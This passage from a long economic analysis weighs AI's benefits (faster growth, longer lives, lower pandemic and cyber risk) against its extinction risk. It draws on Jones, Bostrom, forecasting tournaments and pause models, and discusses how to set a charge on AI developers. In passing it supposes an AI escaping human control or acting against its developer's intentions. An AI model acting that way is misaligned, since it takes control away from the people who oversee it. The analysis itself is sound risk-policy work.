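No reliable dollar estimate exists for the benefit AI brings to people who neither sell nor use it. The measured evidence consists of papers, bug fixes and a discovery whose usefulness is unknown, and none of these has a reliable dollar value. Dollar estimates exist for research in general, but they are averages over other technologies and overlap with consumer surplus. Among the harms, only pollution has a projected cost. If other research could take AI's place, the net total could be positive or negative.

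At 44.1 cents of spillovers per dollar of research, it would take about $356 billion of accumulated AI research to close the $157 billion gap through external benefits alone. The figure would be higher if AI also harmed outsiders, if the spillovers overlapped with what users already gain, or if the research AI displaced would have produced spillovers of its own.

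## How much risk could faster growth and longer lives justify?

Many developers hope for much larger benefits than those counted so far. They expect AI to make the economy grow several times faster and to cure most diseases. If they are right, the gains would far exceed $183 billion a year, and people might reasonably accept much more risk to get them.

Charles Jones, who also calculated how much to spend on AI safety, estimated how much risk faster growth and longer lives could justify in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He assumed the size of these gains rather than estimating it. American living standards have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he made the deliberately generous assumption that AI would raise this to 10%.

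### The model

In the 2023 version of the paper, society chooses once whether to adopt AI. Without it, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off probability δ that everyone dies as soon as the technology arrives. Death counts as zero, so adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × welfare with AI is greater than welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk is

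δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

If the future were worth 100 without AI and 125 with it, the cut-off would be 20%.

The result depends on how much better off people become as they consume more. Jones uses a standard formula for the value of a year of life:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, which he puts at about $40,000. γ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The constant ū makes a year of life today worth six years of consumption. That figure comes from valuing a life at $10 million and dividing by 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year.

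When γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that and 6.9 at ten times, and it never exceeds 7 however high consumption rises. The gains shrink because people buy what matters most to them first. Jones illustrates this in a set of slides by saying that we don't need a fourth flat-screen TV.

The break-even formula used so far, p* = B / (N × V), ignores this effect. If AI made every American ten times richer at once, each would gain $360,000 a year, or $14.4 million over 40 years. Dividing that by $10 million, the value of a life, gives a break-even probability of 144%, which is impossible. With a γ of 2, the break-even probability is 13% (1 − 6/6.9). The simple formula works for gains of $1,000 a year but not for gains this large.

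Jones's own cut-off is lower than 13% because people would get richer even without AI. He discounts future years at an effective rate of 2%, half of which reflects the chance of dying. Unlimited consumption from today would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people fall short of that by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, so their future is worth 325. With AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, and the future is worth 341.7. The cut-off is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

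| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The top row is close to logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same utility however rich people already are. With exactly logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and most people probably would too. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) puts measured risk aversion at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 10% with 10% growth.

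Other inputs matter less. Jones's later paper uses consumption of $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption and raises the 4.9% to about 6%.

### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of that increase comes from longer life, since the formula would still give about 26% if growth stayed at 2% and AI only halved the death rate.

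Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are measured in the same units. For someone who might die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe, only the total chance of dying matters. In this model, an extra year of life at the same standard of living loses value only through discounting, whereas a second car is worth less than the first.

This result depends on a medical advance that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. It also depends on how Jones models population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when people live longer, and every additional person adds to total welfare.

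Harsimony let AI change population growth directly in Jones's model. With harsimony's settings, the acceptable risk was 30%, and it rose to 52% if AI doubled population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Harsimony also tried two rules that give less weight to each additional person as the population grows. The acceptable risk fell from 52% to 36% under one rule and to 8% under the other. Much of the case for accepting a large risk may therefore depend on whether having more people is a benefit in itself.

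With a γ of 2 and unlimited consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if it does.

### When the risk recurs every year

Summaries of Jones's work often quote a figure of 33%, which comes from a simpler model in the same paper. Society runs a dangerous AI for as long as it likes, facing some risk of extinction each year, and then switches it off and keeps the higher consumption. Another year is worthwhile as long as

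δ × v ≤ g

where δ is now the annual risk, v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and g is the growth that the AI adds. If v is 6 and δ is 1%, a year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and adds 10%, so society should start. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

With logarithmic utility, society stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. When γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss from a year of AI is 12% and the gain is only 10%, so society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both annual risks for illustration.

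For the reference case, an annual risk of 0.01%, the same rule requires AI to raise consumption by at least 0.06% a year, or about $25 per American. The threshold is this low because the gain is permanent, and $25 a year for 40 years adds up to the $1,000 cost of one year of risk. The Federal Reserve researchers estimate that AI adds 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which is four to eight times the threshold.

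That comparison is more favorable to AI than any based on consumer surplus, but it assumes that the gains would last if people stopped using AI. A new vaccine would last, but to keep faster paperwork, people would have to accept the risk again every year. Gains that depend on continued use would have to accumulate to $1,000 a year per person, or 2.5% of consumption, to cover the annual risk. At 0.25 points a year, that would take ten years.

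The productivity estimate is uncertain, but even small increases in growth are valuable if they last forever. In Jones's one-off model with a γ of 2, raising growth permanently from 2% to 2.25% justifies a risk of about 0.4%, and raising it to 2.5% justifies about 0.8%.

### Different people would accept different risks

Poorer people gain more from growth. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a one-off risk of up to 10% for faster growth, twice the cut-off for the average American, while someone with double the average would accept at most 2.4%. Most people in the world are much poorer than the average American, so they might accept a larger risk if the growth reached them.

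The people who decide how much risk to take may also be less risk averse than most. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, and Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the same point about the leaders of AI companies. A founder with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 35% risk on everyone's behalf, while the public, with a γ of 2, would accept 4.9%.

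### Growth without AI, and the option of a pause

In the model behind the 33%, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, let the economy keep growing at 2% and spread the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. At a risk of 1% a year, that cuts the accumulated risk from about 31% to 14%. In one other case society should no longer use the AI at all, but in most cases the change was modest. Jones's one-off cut-offs already allow for 2% growth without AI, so this correction doesn't lower them.

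Those cut-offs compare AI now with no AI ever. Jones notes that if waiting would make AI safer, delay may be better than either.

Houlden examined a six-month pause before using an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year. The pause lowered the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raised welfare, by up to 3.27%, only when utility was nearly logarithmic and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the other cases, delaying growth reduced welfare more than the added safety raised it, probably because a more risk-averse society would run such an AI for only a few years anyway.

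He also calculated the best length for a pause. If the annual risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a five-year pause cuts it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In his first results, a pause was worthwhile only when safety improved quickly and people were either patient or not very risk averse. In August 2025, he reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

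### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions. In their baseline, AI takes over economic decision-making, growth jumps from 1.75% to 30% a year, and future welfare is discounted at 3%. They find that society should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 45% if utility is logarithmic, but only about 1 in 100,000 if risk aversion is 2.

Most of the gap between that last figure and Jones's 4.9% comes from how the models value life. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at subsistence consumption is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion. Nothing in the research on what people pay for safety supports a value that high. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as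 in Jones's model, Growiec and Prettner's limit would be about 8%.

They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only at a later date. With logarithmic utility, the faster growth would be worth having if extinction were at least 42 years away. With a risk aversion of 2, extinction would have to be at least 379 years away, or about 85 years using Jones's value of life. If the danger instead keeps rising as the economy grows, they find that a society with a risk aversion of 2 should never build the AI.

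One of their results appears to be a mistake. They report that, with a risk aversion of 2, society should accept a 30% chance of immediate extinction and a further 30% chance later, provided the later danger is at least 1,785 years away. But the immediate risk alone is thousands of times their own limit.

Their estimates of willingness to pay show that an acceptable risk can still be very costly. With logarithmic utility, people would accept a 45% risk if the alternative were no AI. Yet they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk from an AI they were going to build anyway.

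### The value of longer life in money

Economists have also valued longer life in dollars, which makes it easier to compare with the charge. In "The Value of Health and Longevity" (2006), Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated what Americans would pay for lower death rates and better health. They valued a permanent 1% reduction in cancer deaths at about $500 billion, which equals roughly 18 months of the American charge.

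In "The Economic Value of Targeting Aging" (2021), Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated that slowing aging enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for one year. If a year of life is worth $250,000, an extra year for 340 million people is worth $85 trillion. If that year comes 40 years from now, it is worth about $38 trillion today at a 2% discount rate.

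At $10 million each, American lives are worth $3,400 trillion in total, so a gain of $38 trillion is equivalent to a one-off extinction risk of 1.1%. Only part of the $38 trillion can count as a benefit of AI, because AI might not deliver the gain and medicine might eventually deliver it without AI. The table uses two invented assumptions, that AI has a 20% chance of succeeding and that success would bring the gain ten years sooner. At a 3% discount rate, having the gain ten years sooner is worth about a quarter of its full value.

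| | One extra year of life | Ten extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | $38 trillion | $367 trillion |
| Equivalent one-off extinction risk | 1.1% | 10.8% |
| If AI only brings the gain ten years sooner | 0.29% | 2.8% |
| If AI also has only a 20% chance of doing so | 0.06% | 0.55% |

The smallest figure, 0.06%, equals about six years of the reference risk. Adding this benefit to Jones's cut-offs for a lower death rate would count the value of longer life twice, because those cut-offs already include it.

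There is much less evidence for gains in longevity than for gains in productivity. Jones points out that scientists already use AI to predict how proteins fold, search for drugs and read medical images. These are early steps toward treatments, and most candidate drugs fail in trials. Both 10% growth and a fall in the national death rate because of AI are still projections.

### The cost of waiting

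About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, people it could have saved would die during a delay, even if the delay made AI safer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his earlier warnings about human extinction, develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

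He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, the average would be about 1,400 years. Life expectancy would then rise if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which allows a risk of up to 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit is based on average lifespan, but accepting that risk would mean a 97% chance that everyone dies immediately and a 3% chance that people live for 1,400 years on average. Bostrom says that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, and his later models allow for this reluctance. Discounting future years at 3% a year also lowers the limit, from 97% to about 44%, because the distant centuries then count for much less.

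He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. His results include these:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year, no discounting | Risk falls 10% a year, 3% discount rate | Risk falls 50% a year, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7.5 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
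| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18% and raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. Bostrom represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The gain from waiting a year roughly equals the chance of dying before the launch, so only a short wait is worthwhile. In an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighs the same two dangers and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble.

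The 2.5% death rate looks too high for the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people alive today will die later than the next few years, when today's young people are old. Using 0.76% in the same formula lengthens the best wait in this example from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than that, since death rates among people alive today will rise as they age.

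In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have it. He doubts that AI just short of this level would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then must reach patients around the world. If other medical advances did extend life substantially, a longer wait for a safer system would be easier to justify.

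In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and overlooks what people alive today want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He may be right, but nobody has offered them that choice, and their answers about such an unfamiliar future might change once they had thought about it.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that counting only existing people isn't the right view all things considered, but may be part of it. Even among existing people, interests conflict. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young, healthy and comfortable.

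Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, though it would still impose the risk on everyone who voted no.

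## Does AI lower other catastrophic risks, and by how much?

AI might also make other disasters less likely, for example by helping researchers develop a vaccine before a new virus spreads. In the reference case, each 0.001 percentage point reduction in the annual chance of extinction is worth $34 billion a year to Americans. Users' measured gains fall $157 billion short of the American charge, so AI would close the gap if it lowered the annual chance of extinction from other causes by about 0.0046 percentage points.

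### The credit

The credit that AI earns for this protection is

credit = r × s × T − a

Here r is the annual probability of another catastrophe, s is the share of that probability that AI removes, and T is the number of years the reduction lasts. The last term, a, is any risk AI adds over those years that the charge doesn't already cover. The share s should exclude any reduction that medicine or diplomacy would have achieved without AI.

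Suppose other extinction risks total 0.01% a year, and AI adds no yearly risk of its own and halves the others, removing 0.005 percentage points a year. If building AI carries a one-off extinction risk of 1%, the protection takes about 200 years to make up for it. If other risks total 1% a year, it takes two years.

The answer also depends on how long the protection lasts. If it lasts 50 years, AI reduces the total risk only when the other risks are above 0.04% a year. (The formula overstates very large credits, because humanity can go extinct only once.)

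When the AI risk recurs every year, as in the reference case, the result doesn't depend on T. AI adds 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk a year, so it would have to eliminate a baseline risk of 0.01% a year to break even on survival. Halving that baseline would earn a credit of $170 billion a year and leave $170 billion in damages. On these invented numbers, AI would pass the welfare test for Americans despite making extinction more likely, because the $183 billion that users gain exceeds the remaining damages.

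### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

The example treats the two kinds of risk differently, following a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next 20 years than in the next 10. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Building the first AI that could escape human control may be a step risk.

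If AI were purely a step risk and the other catastrophic risks were state risks, each year of delaying AI would expose people to another year of risk from pandemics and nuclear weapons. The delay would reduce the risk from AI only if somebody used the time to make AI safer.

Bostrom thought in 2014 that the ongoing risks of a world without AI were low compared with the one-time risk of the transition to AI, according to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*. He now seems more worried about those ongoing risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that the background risk looks set to increase as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. He also expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

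### How large are the other risks?

Nobody can measure the annual chance of human extinction from past cases, so the estimates are judgments. Toby Ord published his in *The Precipice* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected others in a tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and some of them superforecasters, who have good records at predicting events over shorter periods. Rose Hadshar and the institute set the results beside Ord's:

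| Risk | Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

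A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years. Ord's column includes any event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, not only extinction. That broader definition explains some of the difference between his estimates and the superforecasters', but probably not a 330-fold gap on engineered pathogens.

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Their median forecast was a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, according to the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For AI alone, the AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction.

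These estimates imply very different credits. The next table converts each into an annual risk from everything except AI, and shows how long it would take AI to offset a one-off risk of 1% by halving that annual risk.

| Estimate of extinction risk without AI | Total | Per year | Years to offset 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, four named risks added up | 0.09% | 0.0012% | about 1,700 |
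| Superforecasters, all causes minus AI | 0.62% | 0.008% | about 250 |
| Experts, all causes minus AI | 3% | 0.039% | about 50 |
| Ord, all causes minus AI | 6.7% | 0.069% | about 29 |

The subtractions are rough. Forecasters answered the question about all causes separately, and the superforecasters' total is about twice the sum of their estimates for individual causes. The experts' row gives the median for a wider group minus the AI experts' median. Still, the range is so wide that these errors matter little.

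People who worry most about other catastrophic risks often worry even more about AI, so a high baseline of other risks doesn't necessarily favor building it. On Ord's figures, even an AI that eliminated every other existential risk for a century would remove 6.7 percentage points of risk while adding 10.

The superforecasters had to explain their forecasts and could win money, which are reasons to trust them. But nobody could wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. People who did well at this tended to give lower risks. Hadshar notes there is little evidence on whether such people are also more accurate over several decades. The pathogen figures come from a single survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT's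 release by a month.

The evidence is firmer for natural risks. From how long humanity has survived and how long other mammal species typically last, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes could therefore justify very little credit for AI.

### Disasters that people survive

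The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. In *the extinction tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why most disasters would leave more survivors than that. Some people would survive a nuclear war in bunkers or on remote islands, and even the worst pandemic might not reach every isolated tribe. He suggests that forecasters ranked AI highest because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

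The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 54 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. For AI, the ratio was less than 6. The ranking of the risks therefore depends on which outcome is measured. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI is about four times as likely to cause extinction as the other named risks together, but those risks are nearly three times as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

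Which measure matters more depends on whose lives count. Someone who counts only people now alive should care mostly about expected deaths, so to them a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is a tenth as bad as extinction. On the superforecasters' figures, non-AI risks have about a 0.077% chance of causing such a catastrophe each year. If each such catastrophe killed exactly 10% of people, including 10% of Americans, halving that chance would be worth about $130 billion a year to Americans, compared with $20 billion for halving only the named extinction risks.

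For someone who gives great weight to future generations, the survivors of a nuclear war matter more than their number alone would imply, because they could rebuild, while extinction would leave no one to do so. On this view, a credit for preventing nuclear war does much less to offset a risk of extinction from AI.

### Is it dangerous to stand still?

Some people believe the risks humanity faces without AI are so large that refusing to build it would be reckless. Alexander made this argument in a 2023 essay on a debate about pausing AI. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that the next century without AI would end in death or severe decline at more than 50%. He thought this could happen through engineered diseases or some mixture of economic stagnation, repressive government and falling birth rates.

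If Alexander's whole 50% were extinction risk, it would come to about 0.7% a year. An AI that halved this yearly risk would offset a one-off risk of 1% in three years, and his own 20% in about 64. But much of what he describes is decline that people would survive. Even if AI prevented everything in his 50%, it would reduce the overall risk of extinction only if extinction made up more than 40% of that figure. Alexander thought that short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the danger of collapse, and he didn't conclude that AI companies should hurry.

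#### Getting through the dangerous years faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general argument, which assumes that annual risk depends on the level of technology. Total risk is then the annual risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. If a stage of technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year and lasts 50 years, the total risk from that stage is about 5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total is about 2.5%.

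In one of their examples, the annual risk has reached 0.1% and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from then on. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress skips the risk in those years, which raises the chance of survival to about 65.7%.

The argument works only if technology eventually makes the world almost perfectly safe. If the annual risk never fell close to zero, a catastrophe would happen sooner or later, however fast technology advanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth is a reason to expect safety because, as in Charles Jones's models, richer people will give up more consumption for protection. Risk could therefore rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries, and faster growth would make the safer years arrive sooner.

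In *Strategy* (2026), the business newsletter 2PM took a later version of the paper to mean that leaders should steer carefully but never brake. Trammell and Aschenbrenner more cautiously say that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, and that strict regulation is one of the main ways wealth makes people safer.

Their result is also hard to apply to AI. It concerns speeding up all technology evenly, while an AI boom might speed up some dangers more than the defenses against them. They give an example in which the annual risk equals the level of a dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves independently of it. Humanity may survive forever if the technology grows slowly enough for safety improvements to offset the added danger, but extinction becomes certain if it grows fast enough.

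Faster progress can also change step risks, which come from each advance itself, such as a dangerous experiment with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it happens. Doing one such experiment sooner doesn't change its risk, but doing ten in one year instead of over ten years could be worse, because there is less time to learn from the early ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the annual risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Leaving policy aside, faster progress lowers the total step risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. Nobody knows ζ for AI, though it is probably above 1 if safety researchers need time with each model before developers build the next.

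The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a reason not to stop technological growth altogether, but it doesn't show that AI developers are going too slowly.

Critics of earlier drafts doubted that growth would bring safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology causes the worst risks, whereas in the model, risk came from consumption, according to a *Summary* of his paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers that objection. Carl Shulman's criticism, quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is harder to answer. He objected that the model treats safety policy as though the whole world chose it together. In practice, a country that spends on safety bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so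 even rich countries may spend too little.

### Lasting risks from AI

AI is probably not a pure step risk. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a model in use could act against its developer's intentions in any month, so part of the danger accumulates over time, as the risk of nuclear war does.

If AI halves a baseline risk of 0.01% a year but adds a lasting risk of 0.005% a year, the credit is zero over any period. If the added risk keeps growing, the credit eventually becomes negative. In one scenario from Growiec and Prettner, the annual risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it goes up by the same amount every year while the economy grows at a constant rate. If that amount is 0.0002 percentage points, then after 25 years AI adds as much risk each year as it removes. The accumulated credit peaks at that point at about 0.06%, far too little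 to offset a one-off risk of 1%, and is back to zero after 50 years.

### Getting the same protection more safely

Some protection may not need frontier AI. Suppose specialized tools for vaccine design and disease monitoring could remove 40% of the other risks, while general-purpose AI could remove 50%. General-purpose AI then adds only 10 percentage points of protection. At a baseline of 0.01% a year, it would need 1,000 years instead of 200 to offset a 1% risk.

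Slower development could also bring the same protection later. A year's delay leaves in place the risk AI would have removed in that year, which is 0.005 percentage points in the first example. If the AI risk is 1%, the delay raises the overall chance of survival if it lowers that risk below 0.995%. If other causes carry a 50% chance of extinction per century, the delay would have to lower the AI risk below about 0.65%.

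This comparison leaves out the people who would die of ordinary diseases during the wait, whom Bostrom's calculations include.

Gan considers a scenario in which developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. A developer can cut that risk to 8% by first putting all its computing into safety research, then following the same development path up to a year late. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. Even on Alexander's pessimistic view, a year without AI's protection against other catastrophes would add only about 0.35 percentage points of risk.

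The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and is far higher than the tournament's figures. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If it removes very little, a delay mainly prolongs people's exposure to other risks.

### Pandemics

The best numbers on AI and biological risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, "Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards", which surveyed experts and superforecasters on the annual chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. By spring 2025, at least one AI model appeared to have reached that level, years earlier than most of the forecasters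 had expected.

The experts thought safeguards would prevent most of the increase. With controls on AI models and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, their median estimate fell to 0.4%.

These are opinions about a test score, not observations of epidemics, and skill at answering laboratory questions may not help much with the practical work. They also give little indication of how much protection AI could provide. AI could help to spot outbreaks early, design vaccines and find treatments, and some of this protection would reduce many risks at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that testing wastewater for new diseases reduces the danger from every risky experiment, however many laboratories are running them.

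By the experts' figures, to bring the risk back to 0.3%, AI-assisted defenses would need to prevent a quarter of the remaining epidemics if the safeguards are in place, and four-fifths if they are not. The second target looks very hard to reach soon, because vaccines need trials and factories as well as a design.

AI probably increases the risk of a human-caused epidemic if safeguards are weak. With strong safeguards, we don't know whether it raises or lowers that risk. AI could also reduce natural epidemics, which these figures leave out. The superforecasters thought natural epidemics were slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity.

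The size of the effect is equally uncertain. Raising the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1,200 expected deaths a year worldwide if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 240,000 if each kills 20 million, roughly as many as Covid-19 killed. The reference case has 820,000 expected deaths a year.

### Cyber attack

AI can find flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large technology companies and other organizations access to an unreleased model so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most were still unfixed when the company announced the project.

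Finding a software flaw helps defenders only once someone writes a fix and users install it. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they rarely update. Attackers with similar tools may also exploit the flaw before users install the fix.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers find 10% of them each year. AI helps defenders repair 60 flaws but also triples the share that attackers find. Attackers now find 12 of the remaining 40, so the program is less safe than before. If defenders repaired 80 flaws, attackers would find only 6 of the remaining 20. In this example, defenders have to repair more than two-thirds of the flaws to make the program safer.

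Giving defenders access first, as Glasswing does, should help them reach that point. Defenders also have a longer-term advantage because they can check new software with AI before releasing it. But counts of flaws don't show whether attacks have become rarer or less damaging, so it is also unknown whether AI raises or lowers the risk from cyber attack on balance.

Even a clear improvement in cyber security might earn only a small credit for reducing extinction risk. Most cyber attacks cost money and disrupt services without killing anyone, although an attack on power or water supplies could kill many people. Hadshar's table has no separate estimate for cyber attack. The main benefit would be avoided losses for companies and their customers, and part of that is already counted in the surplus of businesses that pay for AI to check their software.

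## Should benefits reduce the charge or be rewarded separately?

A charge on each unit sold should equal the marginal external damage, the harm one more unit does to people outside the transaction. Users' gains from the product don't lower the charge, because users already weigh those gains against the price when deciding whether to buy.

In the earlier example, each unit of a service did damage of 60, and a charge of 60 left 40 units in use with a net value of 800. Suppose the regulator cuts the charge to 40 because users gain so much. Competing firms lower their price to 40, and people use 20 more units. Those extra units are worth 50 each on average, but each does damage of 60, so the net value falls to 600.

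Unlike consumer surplus, external benefits can justify a lower charge, because buyers ignore them. If each unit does damage of 60 and brings strangers a benefit of 20, the right net charge is 40. But this subtraction is safe only if every unit brings the same benefit and does the same damage, which may not hold because developers can change both.

### When sellers have market power

In 1969, the economist James Buchanan argued that the usual rule can do harm when the seller is a monopolist. A monopolist keeps its price high by selling too little, and a charge makes it sell even less.

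The table gives results for the same example, where the service costs nothing to supply and the ideal level of use is 40 units. In the last two columns, each of two firms chooses its most profitable output given the other's.

| Charge per unit | One seller: units | One seller: net value | Two sellers: units | Two sellers: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 750 | 67 | 444 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 53 | 711 |
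| 40 | 30 | 750 | 40 | 800 |
| 60 | 20 | 600 | 27 | 711 |

With one seller, a charge equal to the full damage is worse than no charge, and the best charge is only 20. If the damage were 30 a unit, the ideal level of use would be 70 units. The monopolist would sell fewer than that even without a charge, so any charge would make things worse.

With two sellers, the full charge is better than none, but a charge of 40 is better than either. Similarly, Goel and Hsieh (1997) conclude in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* that such taxes may still be useful when the distortion from market power is small. According to *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry*, the best tax may also depend on the market power of the firms that sell pollution controls.

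AI customers switch readily between chatbots, which suggests that developers have less power over prices than a monopolist. Buchanan's argument also applies only to risk that grows with use, because a fixed charge on a training run doesn't change the developer's most profitable price. A lower charge also gives sellers less reason to make each unit safer, which the table leaves out.

### Keeping the incentive to take precautions

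In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott criticized economists for taxing a factory's product when the harm came from its smoke. Such a tax gives the factory no reason to burn cleaner fuel.

Reducing a charge to allow for benefits can cause a similar problem. Suppose an AI project has expected damages of 100 and benefits to outsiders of 60, and a precaution costing 50 would prevent all of the damage. The precaution is worthwhile for society, but a regulator who subtracts the benefits from the damages might charge the developer only 40% of whatever damage it does.

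| Policy | Developer's cost without the precaution | Developer's cost with it | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Charge of 40% of damages | 40 | 50 | No |
| Full charge and a fixed credit of 60 | 40 | −10 | Yes |
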